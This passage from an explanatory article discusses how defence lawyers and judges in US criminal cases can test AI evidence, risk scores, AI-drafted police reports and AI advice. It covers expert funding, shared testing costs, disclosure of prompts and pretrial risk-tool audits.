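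Defence experts are harder to arrange. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that poor defendants facing the death penalty have a right to a psychiatrist at public expense, but Abebe and colleagues call the law on other experts ambiguous. They recommend public money for technical staff in defenders' offices, modelled on the Legal Aid Society's Digital Forensics Unit in New York City. Academics could also build ready-made tests and write sworn statements about a tool's known faults that any lawyer could file.

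Sharing the work of testing makes sense because the same software is often used in many cases. If a thorough test costs $60,000, few public defenders could justify it for one client, but spread across 300 cases it costs $200 per case. The defence would still have to check the inputs and conditions of each case.

When a judge consults AI and tells the parties, they can do most of the testing themselves. Computing researchers Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* that everyone in a case must know when an AI result contributes to a decision, and that judges should listen to arguments about facts the system did not consider. To make these arguments useful, the judge should circulate the AI's answer along with the prompt and any documents supplied with it. Each side could then put the question in its own words and report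 any change in the answer. This would have exposed the weakness of the ChatGPT answers in *Ross*, which depended on how the question was worded.

### Matching the method to the use

| How AI enters the case | What to ask for first | How to test it | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, such as a DNA or face match | Version, settings, inputs and a licence to run the program | Change the assumptions, and check error rates on similar cases | Whether a huge likelihood ratio is the right size |
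| Risk score | Answers, weights and local results | Recalculate the score, or compare it with a readable model | How far the score influenced the judge |
| Report or summary | Original recording or files, first draft and the user's notes | Compare the text with its source, and rerun the tool to look for repeated faults | Omissions that nobody has time to find |
| Private adviser | Notice, prompt and answer | Reword the question, and check the sources | Any use that nobody disclosed |

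A court-appointed expert is worth the expense mainly for testing evidence and scores. To check an AI-drafted police report, a lawyer who has the recording needs time more than expertise. Research licences matter for reports too, because an outside study of thousands of drafts could show whether a program regularly removes witnesses' doubts, which no single case would reveal.

Case-by-case testing is hardest at bail hearings, which are so short that someone must test the risk score beforehand. California requires audits of pretrial risk tools every three years, and Moore and colleagues want other states to do the same and to include tools used for sentencing, parole and forensic evidence. They also want tools to report the probability of a specified outcome instead of the label "high risk". A lawyer with a published local audit could tell the judge in one sentence how many people with the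 client's score had come back to court.
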